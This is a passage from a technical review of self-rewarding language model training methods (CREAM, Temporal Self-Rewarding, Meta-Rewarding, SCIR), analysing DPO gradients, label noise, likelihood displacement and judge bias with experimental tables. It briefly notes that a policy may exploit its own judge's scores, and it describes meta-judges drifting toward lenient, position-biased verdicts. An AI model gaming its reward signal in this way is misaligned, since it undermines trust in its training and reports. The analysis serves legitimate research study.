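Five responses form ten pairs. If the models order eight of them the same way and two the opposite way, $\tau$ is 0.6. CREAM converts this to $(1+\tau)/2 = 0.8$, the share of pairs in the same order, and averages it over all prompts to get $C$ for the round.

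Every pair in the round gets this same average, so CREAM does not treat doubtful pairs more cautiously than clear ones. Wang and colleagues also tried a separate $C$ for each prompt, but on Llama 3 this lowered the final accuracy from 83.4% to 82.2%. They attribute the average's advantage to its lower variance. An estimate for a single prompt rests on only ten comparisons.

In the first self-labelled round, the initial model, M0, is its own reference, so its implicit reward is zero for every response and can't be used to rank them. Wang and colleagues' published code instead ranks the responses by their probability under M0. Arithmetic alone then makes some disagreement likely with the ranking from M1, the model after supervised training, because M1's implicit reward subtracts the logarithm of that same probability.

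### The decline of Llama 2

The main experiments used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 8 billion. Supervised training on about 3,400 Open Assistant examples produced M1, and two rounds of training on the model's own labels produced M2 and M3. The prompts came from Open Assistant and from the training questions of five tasks: ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge (science), OpenBookQA (science facts), SIQA (social situations) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The table shows average percentage accuracy on the tasks' test questions. M1 scored 49.35 with Llama 2 and 80.24 with Llama 3.

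| Method | Llama 2, M2 | Llama 2, M3 | Llama 3, M2 | Llama 3, M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-rewarding | 48.00 | 40.08 | 80.99 | 80.71 |
| With a KL-style penalty | 48.40 | 48.08 | 81.03 | 81.81 |
| Soft labels, $C$ set by hand | 48.22 | 49.95 | 80.89 | 81.29 |
| CREAM | 48.83 | 50.51 | 81.72 | 83.37 |
| External reward | 58.86 | 59.35 | 83.09 | 82.12 |

Under plain self-rewarding, Llama 2 lost 9.3 points, most of them in the second self-labelled round. In that round, accuracy fell on all five tasks, by 10 to 12 points on the two ARC tests and OpenBookQA and by less on the others. Scoring required an exact match with the expected answer, so some of the loss could come from answers in the wrong format. Llama 3 hardly changed over the same two rounds.

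CREAM prevented the collapse, but it raised Llama 2 only 1.2 points above M1. Soft labels with a hand-picked $C$ reached 49.95%, so most of this protection did not depend on measuring consistency. Even the KL-style penalty, which discourages large differences between the probability ratios of the two responses, kept Llama 2 at 48.08%. Measuring consistency mattered more for Llama 3, where CREAM scored 2.1 points higher than soft labels with a hand-picked $C$.

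The external reward combined a separate reward model, InternLM2, with the correct answers to the training questions. It raised Llama 2's score by 10 points, about eight times CREAM's gain, so Llama 2 could have learned far more from these prompts with better labels. On Llama 3, CREAM finished slightly ahead of the external reward, almost entirely because the model trained with the external reward fell from 80.8% to 76.0% on GSM8K in the last round.

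Longer runs on Llama 3 showed that the plain loop was declining there too, only later:

| Method | M2 | M3 | M4 | M5 | M6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-rewarding | 80.99 | 80.71 | 79.32 | 75.55 | 68.59 |
| CREAM | 81.72 | 83.37 | 83.65 | 83.08 | 82.73 |

CREAM peaked at M4 and then lost about a point, while the plain loop ended nearly 12 points below M1. Two plain rounds also lowered the average of a larger model, Llama 2 13B, from 55.4% to 49.3%, while CREAM raised it to 57.5%.

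### Agreement without accuracy

CREAM made successive models much more consistent with each other. On Llama 3, the consistency rate between M1 and M2 was 0.39 under plain self-rewarding and 0.73 under CREAM. Between M2 and M3, it was 0.46 under plain self-rewarding and 0.92 under CREAM. In the later CREAM rounds, it stayed between 0.81 and 0.89.

The plain loop's figures complicate the account of self-confirming labels. A rate below one half means that successive models reversed more rankings than they kept. M1 and M2 agreed on both the best and the worst of five responses for only 3% of prompts, whereas random rankings would agree on 5%. But these responses were new. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* that a model's implicit reward usually stays very close to the original labels on pairs it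 has already trained on. The plain loop can therefore become more confident about old pairs while its rankings of new ones remain unstable.

CREAM's first-round value is also unclear. The paper's appendix gives an average of 0.39 for CREAM's own training samples in that round, which conflicts with the 0.73 above. If training used 0.39, the loss would have pushed margins towards $\log(0.39/0.61) = -0.45$, in favour of the responses that M1 had ranked worst. The derivation of the soft label does not cover this case, because no nonnegative $\lambda$ gives a $C$ below one half. Wang and colleagues consider 0.39 acceptable, but if training used it, more cautious learning from the model's own preferences cannot explain Llama 3's gain of 1.5 points in the first round.

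The bigger weakness is that consistency can rise without accuracy improving. Each model learns from labels that its predecessor produced, so the two tend to share errors, and comparing them cannot reveal the errors they share. Wang and colleagues measured how often their models ranked pairs correctly, and even CREAM's accuracy did not exceed about 70%. If two successive models each ordered 70% of pairs correctly and agreed on 92%, they would both be right on 66% and both be wrong on 26%, so nearly nine-tenths of each model's errors would be shared. If their errors were independent, they would agree on only 58% of pairs.

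High agreement also weakens the remedy, because CREAM approaches plain self-rewarding as the consistency rate $C$ approaches 1. If 70% of labels are right and the model cannot distinguish them from the wrong ones, the best target confidence is 70%, which corresponds to a margin of 0.85. A consistency rate of 0.92 allows the margin to reach 2.4 for both correctly and incorrectly labelled pairs.

A soft label is a good correction when a known share of labels is wrong at random, but a model's errors usually follow a pattern. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) reports that DPO losses designed for noisy preferences still performed poorly when the errors were systematic, and attributes this to the theory behind those losses, which assumes random label flips.

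A better comparison model helps when the policy is weak. When Wang and colleagues replaced M0 with the external reward in the consistency calculation, Llama 2's average after one round rose from 48.8% to 50.2%, while Llama 3's barely changed. Averaging the rewards of three versions of Llama 3 trained with different learning rates was less useful. It gave 81.3% after two rounds, 2 points below CREAM. Such versions are likely to share many errors.

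Consistency can still indicate quality to some extent, and models can sometimes improve their judgement by becoming more consistent. *ConsistRM* (2026) uses consistency to train judges without human labels, and reports small gains on tests of judging ability, of 1.3 points for Qwen3-14B and 1.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B.

### Reruns on newer models

Llama 2 and Llama 3 are now far behind current models, and Llama 2's collapse does not happen in every model. Zhou and colleagues ran a plain loop on Mistral 7B, using the model's own implicit reward to label the data. Over three rounds, the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 10.7% to 14.2%, while its GSM8K accuracy stayed near 37.5%. They did not test CREAM. They used only 4,000 prompts per round and half of CREAM's learning rate, which may have limited the damage from wrong labels.

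The closest replication is by Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*. They ran three rounds of plain self-rewarding and of CREAM on four newer models, with a prompted judge that gave each response a yes-or-no verdict. The main experiments used safety prompts, and GPT-5 determined whether the responses were acceptable.

With Llama 3.2 3B, the share of acceptable responses fell from 88.6% to 45.4% under plain self-rewarding and to 56.4% under CREAM. CREAM again reduced the decline but came nowhere near stopping it this time. The larger models improved under plain self-rewarding, with Llama 3.1 8B rising from 89.9% to 92.2% and Qwen2.5 7B from 86.6% to 90.1%. Plain self-rewarding also raised Qwen3 4B's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, from 62.4% to 69.6%. This left little for CREAM to fix, and the score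 with CREAM was 69.8%.

The accuracy of the first labels probably explains much of this difference. Before training, the judge's verdicts matched GPT-5's on 84.8% of responses for Llama 3.1 8B and on 71.8% for Llama 3.2 3B. When Zhu and colleagues corrected at least 30% of the smaller model's wrong verdicts, that model also improved for a round or two. When they made the larger model's verdicts worse, its performance began to decline. These figures are for verdicts on single responses, so they are not directly comparable with the 70% ranking accuracy in the CREAM experiments.

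Zhu and colleagues also separated the direct harm of bad labels from the harm that the loop adds. They corrupted some of Llama 3.1 8B's labels in the first round only, and trained one policy on them. They then continued training from this policy in two branches, each using its own new responses. One branch used a judge that changed along with the policy, and the other used a frozen copy of the original judge. The table shows the change in the share of acceptable responses over the next two rounds, in percentage points.

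| First-round verdicts matching GPT-5 | Judge changes with the policy | Judge frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 80.6% | −1.6 | 0 to −0.1 |
| 76.3% | −7.2 | 0 to −0.1 |
| 72.1% | −12.8 | −0.1 |
| 67.8% | −9.2 | −0.4 |
| 17.0% | −48.8 | −6.0 |

This is stronger evidence of compounding than Llama 2's decline, where the policy, judge and training pairs all changed together. One round of bad labels did lasting damage to the judge, which then mislabelled later responses that nobody had tampered with. A frozen judge also made errors, but they did not grow.

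Freezing the judge has a drawback when the labels start out mostly right. Without corrupted labels, Llama 3.1 8B reached 92.2% with a changing judge and 91.5% with a frozen one, a small difference that Zhu and colleagues do not claim is statistically significant. The changing judge's agreement with GPT-5 also rose from 84.8% to 91.1%, while the frozen judge's stayed at 84.8%. The same link between policy and judge can therefore strengthen correct judgements as well as mistakes.

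They also tested a compromise that lets the judge change but halves the part of each training update that would most directly alter its verdicts. They identified that part by calculating how the verdicts on 16 fixed responses depend on the model's parameters. With Llama 3.2 3B, this raised the final share of acceptable responses from 45.4% to 84.4%, above CREAM's 56.4% but below the 88.6% that the model had before any self-rewarding.

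## Temporal Self-Rewarding: the shrinking gap between chosen and rejected responses

CREAM limits how much a model learns from labels that may be wrong. Labels can also become harder to assign correctly in a self-judging loop, because an improving policy writes fewer clearly bad responses. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this change in Llama 3.1 8B in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*. To counter it, they proposed taking rejected responses from a past version of the model and chosen ones from a preview of its next version.

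### A ninefold smaller score gap

Wang and colleagues first ran four rounds of plain self-rewarding, using thousands of new prompts in each round and the original five-point scoring instructions. GPT-4o-mini then rated the pairs from every round as a fixed judge, and the average gap between its scores for chosen and rejected responses shrank ninefold over the four rounds. The paired responses also grew more alike, as measured by the cosine similarity of their representations in the model's last layer. A representation is the list of numbers a layer computes for a text, and cosine similarity measures how nearly two such lists point the same way. They attribute both changes to a loss of variety, which earlier work had found after preference training.

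The gap could also shrink because the policy's own judge gets worse at picking out the responses that GPT-4o-mini would rate highest and lowest. A judge that picked at random would produce an average gap of zero, however varied the responses were. The rising similarity supports the researchers' explanation but doesn't show how much of the ninefold fall that explanation accounts for.

Meanwhile, the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4o as the judge, rose from 5.96% before the first round to 10.99%, 15.71%, 17.08% and 19.69% after the four rounds. The paper describes training as collapsing when the responses converge, but the policy was still improving in the fourth round, and by more than in the third.

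### Two ways the DPO update can fade

For one preference pair with implicit margin $m$, the gradient of the DPO loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\underbrace{\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)}_{\text{weight}}\;\underbrace{\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)}_{\text{direction}}$$

The direction is the parameter change that most increases the chosen response's log-probability relative to the rejected one's. The weight, a number between 0 and 1, scales that change.

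The weight shrinks as the policy separates the pair more clearly. It is 0.5 at a margin of zero, 0.27 at 1, 0.12 at 2 and 0.02 at 4. The small weight is mostly harmless, since the policy has by then learned the label. The weight also resets each round in this loop, because the current policy becomes the next reference and every new pair starts from a margin of zero.

The training gradient shrinks when the two responses are nearly the same, because raising the probability of one requires almost the same parameter changes as raising the probability of the other, so the two terms mostly cancel. If both Moon responses open with the same twenty words, the gradients for those words cancel completely and only the rest of the text contributes. Another round doesn't help if the policy keeps generating nearly identical responses.

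In its appendix, Temporal Self-Rewarding confuses these two effects. It treats a margin near zero as a sign that the chosen and rejected responses are similar, although the margin starts near zero for every pair. It also argues that pairs with more distinct responses keep the margin large and therefore the gradient strong, but a large margin makes the weight small. More plausibly, such pairs have a larger direction term, so the margin grows quickly and the weight then falls.

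### What the upper bound proves

Wang and colleagues support their account with a theorem. If $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the representations of the chosen and rejected responses, then

$$\big\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big\| \le C\,\|h_w - h_l\|$$

By the mean value theorem, the change in a smooth function between two points is at most the distance between them times the function's steepest slope along the way. $C$ is that steepest slope. If the representations converge while $C$ stays bounded, the direction term must approach zero.

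But $C$ depends on the pair and the model, and the proof does not rule out that $C$ grows from round to round as the distance shrinks. An upper bound also doesn't show how large the gradient actually was, and the researchers report no measurements of it. They did measure cosine similarity, but it ignores the size of the representations, so two representations can point in the same direction and still be far apart.

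A deeper problem is that the proof treats responses as points in a continuous space, while text is made of separate tokens (words or parts of words). Suppose the two responses are single tokens, $a$ and $b$. The model gives every token a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The gradient of $\log p(a)$ with respect to the logits is $e_a - p$, where $e_a$ has a 1 at token $a$ and zeros elsewhere, and $p$ is the vector of probabilities. Subtracting the gradient for $b$ leaves $e_a - e_b$, which has length $\sqrt{2}$ whether the tokens are synonyms or opposites. Similar meaning alone therefore does not make the whole update disappear, though effects on the model's inner layers may still cancel.

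Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, give a firmer result about when the signal vanishes. If the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

When the two distributions coincide, their ratio is 1 everywhere and the policy stays at the reference. Small differences can still matter if they are consistent. With $\beta = 0.1$, if a kind of response is 10% more common among the chosen than among the rejected, its probability relative to kinds that are equally common in both is multiplied by $1.1^{10}$, or about 2.6. Real training may stop well short of this optimum, but a judge's slight, steady preference for longer text can move a policy far from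 the reference even when each pair looks closely matched.

### When both responses become less probable

Similar pairs can also harm the model. The DPO loss depends on the difference between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, and that difference can grow while both fall. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term likelihood displacement for cases where the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls as the training loss decreases. Because probabilities sum to one, other responses must become more likely.

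Their simplest experiment used one prompt and one-word answers. When they trained the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. "No" and "Never" have similar representations, so subtracting one from the other removes much of what they share, including their negative meaning. What remains can favour an unrelated or opposite word. The result is also evidence that the upper bound doesn't prove training on similar pairs stops, because this similar pair changed the model drastically.

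For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a score that predicts displacement. Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of the model's last-layer representations over all positions in the chosen and the rejected response:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when two lists of numbers are large and point the same way. When the researchers trained models on separate sets of 512 pairs, sets with higher CHES scores always produced a larger fall in the chosen responses' log-probability. Comparing only the final representation of each response did not predict the fall. Wang and colleagues measured something close to this final-representation comparison, so the rising similarity in their loop is not evidence that displacement took place there.

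Another experiment resembles a self-judging round more closely. Llama 3 8B wrote two responses to each of a set of unsafe prompts, and a judge marked refusals as better than compliance. Both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts, and a reward model broke these ties. DPO on the resulting pairs cut the refusal rate on the same prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%. Breaking the ties at random gave similar results, so the drop did not depend on the reward model's choices. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop.

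Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, formalise Nguyen and colleagues' point that the DPO loss constrains the policy only on responses in the data set. They prove that the loss also follows from a weaker objective, whose penalty covers only those responses. If $t$ is a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference, this penalty contains the term $t \log t$, which is lowest at $t = 1/e \approx 0.37$ rather than at 1. The best policy under the weaker objective makes every labelled response, including the chosen ones, at most 0.37 times as probable as under the reference, as long as some unlabelled response has at least as high a reward.

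Displacement is often harmless, because the probability can move to responses as good as the chosen one. But in a loop that samples new responses every round, the responses that gained probability make up more of the next round's pairs.

### How small gaps produce wrong labels

A smaller gap also makes labels less reliable. As a hypothetical example, suppose a judge's score for each response is its true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The difference between two scores has a standard deviation of $0.5\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$, so the judge ranks a pair with true gap $g$ in the wrong order with probability $\Phi(-g/0.71)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

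| True gap | Pairs the judge mislabels | Average true advantage of the chosen response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 24% | 0.26 |
| 0.3 | 34% | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 44% | 0.01 |

The last column gives the average advantage, with mislabelled pairs counted as negative. When the gap shrinks ninefold, from 0.9 to 0.1, this average falls about 64-fold, because the responses are closer and more of the labels are wrong.

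The judge's own scores may not show the problem. If a policy wrote seven responses of equal quality, this noise alone would put the highest score about 1.35 points above the lowest on average. A loop that pairs the highest- and lowest-scored responses would still record a wide gap, so an outside rating such as GPT-4o-mini's is useful.

Averaging more measurements resolves small differences only slowly. In a related setting, *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (2026) sampled 16 continuations for each estimate of a reasoning step's value. This resolved only 2.3% to 24.0% of adjacent differences, depending on the model.

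### Rejected responses from the past, chosen ones from the future

The temporal method keeps the supervised model from before the first round and uses it throughout. Each round works as follows:

1. The current policy and the initial model each write seven responses to every prompt, and the current policy scores all fourteen.
2. The current policy's best response becomes the chosen one. The initial model's worst becomes the rejected one, unless the current policy's own worst scores as low or lower.
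3. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary model, which serves as a preview of the next policy.
4. The temporary model writes seven more responses, and the current policy scores them. If the best of these beats the chosen response, it takes its place.
5. The current policy, not the temporary one, trains on the improved pairs and becomes the next policy.

The table compares two temporal rounds with four plain ones. Each figure is a percentage on AlpacaEval 2.0 after the last round.

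| Model | Plain, win rate | Temporal, win rate | Plain, length-controlled | Temporal, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.42 | 8.20 | 3.37 | 3.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.69 | 29.44 | 19.92 | 27.94 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.91 | 33.66 | 35.57 | 38.70 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.14 | 35.90 | 21.53 | 34.01 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.58 | 35.16 | 25.48 | 30.58 |

The gains were large for the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and mostly remained after correcting for length. The 3-billion-parameter model's win rate more than doubled, but its length-controlled win rate did not change, so longer responses probably explain that gain. The advantage was small at 70 billion parameters.

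Llama 3.1 8B also scored higher with the temporal loop than with the plain one on tests with fixed answers, though the differences were smaller. Accuracy on GSM8K was 53.0% before training, 55.0% after four plain rounds and 56.3% after two temporal ones. On the programming test HumanEval, the figures were 22.0%, 23.8% and 26.2%, so the two loops differed by only four problems out of 164. Neither loop reduced accuracy in mathematics, whereas Yuan and colleagues saw a decline with Llama 2 70B.

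Wang and colleagues ran half as many temporal rounds as plain ones because each temporal round trains twice. This equalises the number of DPO runs, but not the sampling. A temporal round uses 21 responses per prompt, so two rounds need 42, while four plain rounds of seven need 28. Picking extremes from a larger pool widens the gap by itself. A plain loop with 14 or 21 responses per prompt would have shown how much of the gain comes from the larger pool.

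### Which half of the method matters

To separate the effects of the two parts, the researchers ran four rounds with old rejected responses but no temporary model. Llama 3.1 8B's win rate rose to 11.61%, 19.69%, 27.20% and finally 29.06%, almost the same as the full method's 29.44% after an equal number of DPO runs. The length-controlled rates were 25.73% without the temporary model and 27.94% with the full method. Most of the improvement therefore came from the old rejected responses, while the temporary model mainly halved the number of rounds needed.

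The first of these four rounds serves as a check because the current policy is still the initial model, so the "old" responses are just seven extra samples. In that round, the win rate was only 0.6 points above plain self-rewarding. The advantage appeared later, once the two models had diverged.

The temporary model may be more useful where answers can be checked. *Learning from the Near Future* (2026) reports consistent gains on reasoning tasks when a model learns from a slightly later version of itself during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

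Gains levelled off even with old rejected responses, falling from 7.5 points in the third round to 1.9 in the fourth, so a narrowing gap is probably not the only cause. Ordinary iterative DPO also levels off. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) reports length-controlled win rates of 40.02%, 42.15% and 42.38% over three rounds. *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (2024) reports the same pattern with both human and synthetic labels. It suggests that many training problems become too easy for the improved model, while the hardest ones yield no correct answer to prefer. Using new problems in every round brought steadier progress.

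### Whether old responses still teach anything

Pan and colleagues' experiments seem to contradict the claim that the rejected response is important. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on response pairs that a separate 27-billion-parameter reward model had rated for quality. When the rejected response was always the worst available, improving the chosen one from low quality to the best raised the length-controlled win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the chosen response was always the best, replacing a good rejected response with the worst raised the win rate only from 33.6% to 36.5%. When they widened the gap without changing the chosen responses, the gain was 0.8 to 1.4 points.

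The difference probably lies in how reliable the labels were. Pan and colleagues used a strong outside judge, and even their narrow-gap pairs differed by more than one point on its scale. They conclude that contrast matters, but that once there is enough of it, worse rejected responses add little. In a self-judging loop, the gap may shrink below that level, and old responses then help by making it easier to tell which response is better. Better labels in one round also lead to better chosen responses in the next, an effect that a single round of DPO on fixed data cannot show.

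However, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, notes that obviously bad rejected responses may teach a model coarse preferences about format or refusal but not subtle truthfulness. For example, if the initial model's answer about the Moon is a rambling fragment, rejecting it teaches the policy to write complete explanations, but not whether the Moon turns.

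Pushing down responses that the policy has already abandoned can also damage the rest of its output. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. Consider one choice among several options with probabilities $p_j$. A small gradient step of size $\eta$ that lowers the logarithm of $p_l$, the rejected option's probability, changes that of every other option $i$ by about

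$$\Delta \log p_i \approx \eta\Big(p_i + p_l - \sum_j p_j^2\Big)$$

Suppose the chosen option has a probability of 0.2. If the rejected option and a third option have 0.4 each, the bracket is +0.24 for the chosen option, so its probability rises. If the rejected option has only 0.05 and the third has 0.75, the bracket is −0.36 for the chosen option and +0.20 for the third. Pushing down an unlikely option therefore moves probability from the chosen option to the most likely one. DPO also pushes the chosen response up, but this may not offset the loss.

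Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, measured the combined result in a 410-million-parameter model after several passes through the data. The log-probability of rejected responses fell by 26.35 and that of chosen responses by 11.90, while that of the most probable output rose by 5.85. The margin between chosen and rejected responses therefore grew by 14.45, so training would look successful to anyone tracking only the margin. When Mouiche and Bahi weakened the push against rejected responses that had become very improbable, the margin grew by only 8.5 to 8.9, but the log-probability of chosen responses rose by more than 1.

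The fading weight in the DPO gradient gives little protection against squeezing in the temporal method, because it returns to 0.5 in every round, even for an old response that earlier rounds have already made very unlikely. Ren and Sutherland warn that squeezing could do more harm in self-rewarding and other iterative loops, because it strengthens a model's existing biases. The benchmark gains suggest that squeezing did no great harm over two rounds with one pass through the data each, though longer runs would be a harder test.

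### The judge is still the model

A wider gap reduces mislabelling from random noise, but it does not correct a consistent bias in the current policy, which assigns every score in the temporal method. Suppose the initial model wrote the short, correct answer about the Moon and the current policy writes the long, mistaken one. A judge that overrates long, tidy text may give the short answer the lowest of all fourteen scores. The method would then pair the mistaken answer as chosen with the correct one as rejected, with a wide gap between their scores, and could do so again in later rounds. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method also depends on self-rewarding producing some improvement, which it then amplifies.

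A further experiment replaced the self-judge with Auto-J, a separate 13-billion-parameter model trained to evaluate responses. Llama 3.1 8B's win rate then reached 28.94% in the plain loop and 35.40% in the temporal one, both higher than with self-judging. But the temporal loop's length-controlled win rate fell from 26.61% after the first round to 19.87% after the second, compared with 27.94% with the self-judge and a final 19.59% in the plain loop with Auto-J. Using old rejected responses therefore strengthened the effect of the outside judge's preferences too, and much of that effect seems to have been longer text.

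## Meta-Rewarding: training the judge along with the policy

The temporal method and its predecessors train the model only on pairs of responses, so any improvement in its judging is a side effect. Wu, Yuan and colleagues argued in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) that this limits how far the policy can improve, because if the judge doesn't improve too, the policy soon stops learning from its scores or starts to exploit them. They therefore also had the model compare its own judgements and trained it on the results.

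### Three roles for one model

One model serves as policy, judge and meta-judge (a judge of judgements). Wu and colleagues started from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model and first trained it on the human-checked judgements from the original self-rewarding experiment. Each of four rounds then used 5,000 new prompts:

1. The policy writes seven responses to each prompt.
2. The judge scores every response 11 times on the original five-point scale, and the average becomes the response's reward.
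3. For each prompt, the meta-judge takes the response whose 11 scores vary most. It compares the judgements of that response two at a time, in both orders, and picks the more accurate one.
4. An Elo rating, fitted with a formula like Bradley–Terry, ranks the judgements. The best and worst form a preference pair for the judge.
5. DPO trains the model on the response pairs and the judgement pairs together.

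Rounds three and four left out the judgement pairs and trained only on responses.

This could help a judge that catches a mistake only occasionally. Suppose each judgement has a 10% chance of mentioning the error in the long Moon response. The chance that at least one of 11 judgements mentions it is then 69%, and the meta-judge may find it easier to recognise a valid objection than to think of one. Training on that judgement would make the judge catch such errors more often. If each judgement has only a 1% chance of mentioning the error, the chance that at least one does falls to 10%. If the judge never mentions it, the meta-judge has no judgement to select that does.

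The researchers also favoured shorter responses when scores were close. If $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest average scores for a prompt, the chosen response is the shortest one that scores at least

$$(1-\rho)\,S_{\max} + \rho\,S_{\min}$$

and the rejected response is the longest one in a matching band at the bottom. The parameter $\rho$ rose from 0 in the first round to 0.4 in the last. For the Moon responses, with average scores of 4.67 and 3.33, the threshold at $\rho = 0.4$ is 4.13. The short, correct answer falls below it, so the mistaken one is still chosen.

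### Better responses, but little lasting gain in judging

The table compares Meta-Rewarding with the self-rewarding baseline, which used the same kind of length control but no judgement pairs. All figures are percentages. The first two rows give length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the others give how often the model's judge agreed with GPT-4 or with people about which response was better.

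| Measure | Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | Plain | 25.5 | 26.9 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 35.5 |
| | Meta-Rewarding | 25.5 | 27.9 | 32.7 | 35.5 | 39.4 |
| Agreement with GPT-4, fixed pairs | Plain | 51.5 | 56.5 | 52.7 | 55.7 | 53.0 |
| | Meta-Rewarding | 51.5 | 56.5 | 55.1 | 58.6 | 57.4 |
| Agreement with GPT-4, pairs picked by the judge | Plain | 61.7 | 55.2 | 54.9 | 61.1 | 64.4 |
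| | Meta-Rewarding | 61.7 | 60.1 | 61.6 | 63.4 | 64.5 |
| Agreement with people | Plain | 63.2 | 63.0 | 64.1 | 60.2 | 61.5 |
| | Meta-Rewarding | 63.2 | 57.7 | 66.6 | 63.4 | 63.0 |

Meta-Rewarding finished 4 points ahead of the plain loop on win rate. Most of that lead appeared in round four, two rounds after judge training had stopped. The two loops used different values of $\rho$ in that round, but the plain loop reached only 35.8% with a value closer to Meta-Rewarding's. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder questions, Meta-Rewarding's final score was 29.1% and the plain loop's was 27.3%, each with a margin of error of about 2 points. GPT-4 judged the answers on both benchmarks, so neither result shows whether the answers became more accurate.

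The evidence that the judge improved is weaker. One test used only 170 fixed pairs, so each figure has a standard error of almost 4 points, and Llama 3 had agreed with GPT-4 on 56.0% of them before this training. On pairs that the judge picked itself, the plain loop's judge had caught up by round four. Agreement with people peaked at the end of judge training and then fell back to its starting level. Wu and colleagues think it fell because the model's responses had drifted away from the human-written ones in that test. The other two tests used responses from the original Llama 3, so none of the three measured how well the judge scored the later policies' responses, which is its job in the loop.

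### Crowding at the top of the scale

The meta-judge also developed a bias towards higher scores. When two judgements gave the same response different scores, it preferred the higher-scoring one 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. A higher score for the same response is no sign that the judgement is more accurate. By the second round, a judgement that deducted points for the Moon mistake would almost always lose to one that missed it.

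Training on these verdicts made the judge more lenient. The average score it gave rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 after two rounds. The responses in this test all came from the original Llama 3, so better answers cannot explain the rise.

Raising every score by the same amount would not change the preference pairs, because they depend only on the order of the scores. But scores cannot go above 5, so as they approach that limit, the same difference in quality produces a smaller difference in score. For example, suppose the judge gives a good response 5 in 95% of its judgements and a slightly worse one 5 in 90%, and otherwise gives 4. If it scores each response once, they tie 86% of the time. If it scores each 11 times and the scores are averaged, the better response ranks first 50% of the time, the two tie 32% of the time, and the worse one ranks first 18% of the time. This can happen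 even when responses stay as varied as before, so it differs from the loss of variety that Temporal Self-Rewarding describes.

Wu and colleagues report that ties were common and that improvements became harder to detect as responses approached the maximum score. The judge's use of scores such as 4.75 and 4.9 partly reduced this problem, although its instructions called for whole points. Wu and colleagues suggest scoring several aspects separately or comparing responses directly. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) instead updates the criteria for judging AI agents as the agents improve, replacing those that give the same result on nearly every run with sharper ones.

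The meta-judge's position bias also grew. It picked whichever judgement came first 44% of the time in the first round and 68% in the second, or 88% when the two scores were equal. The researchers gave less weight to wins in the favoured position, but they say the remaining bias hindered further improvement in round three.

### Training two internal judges to agree

A DPO-trained model can judge its own responses in two ways, by answering a scoring prompt or by using its implicit reward. Zhou and colleagues compared these methods in a plain self-rewarding loop with Mistral 7B. Over three rounds, the two methods disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs, about as often as random labels would. Since exactly one method is right about each disputed pair, their average accuracy could be at most about 75%, even if every label they agreed on were correct.

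Their method, SCIR (self-consistent internal rewards), trains the two to agree and uses DPO only on pairs where they already do. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that the two judges give to the first response being better. When one judge's confidence exceeds 70%, the loss holds its probability $p$ fixed and adjusts the other's. The published loss has two terms, which simplify to

$$-q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

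This loss is linear in $q$. If $p$ is above one half, the loss keeps falling until $q = 1$, so 70% confidence from one judge pushes the other towards certainty. CREAM's soft labels, by contrast, limit how confident the model can become. SCIR needs a push of this kind because two judges that assigned 50% to every comparison would agree perfectly but give the policy no training signal.

After three rounds, SCIR raised Mistral 7B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 10.8% to 24.9%. The plain loop with a prompted judge ended almost unchanged at 10.7%, and a loop with an external reward model reached 15.9%. With the stronger Mistral 7B Instruct, SCIR raised the win rate from 22.1% to 35.0%, compared with 23.5% to 24.0% for the plain loop. Accuracy on GSM8K barely changed under any of these methods.

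Agreement training accounts for only part of the gain. When Zhou and colleagues left it out of the last round, the win rate still rose from 18.5% to 22.7%, while the full method reached 24.9%. SCIR's prompted judge also compared responses directly and averaged its verdicts over four prompts, whereas the plain loop's judge scored each response separately.

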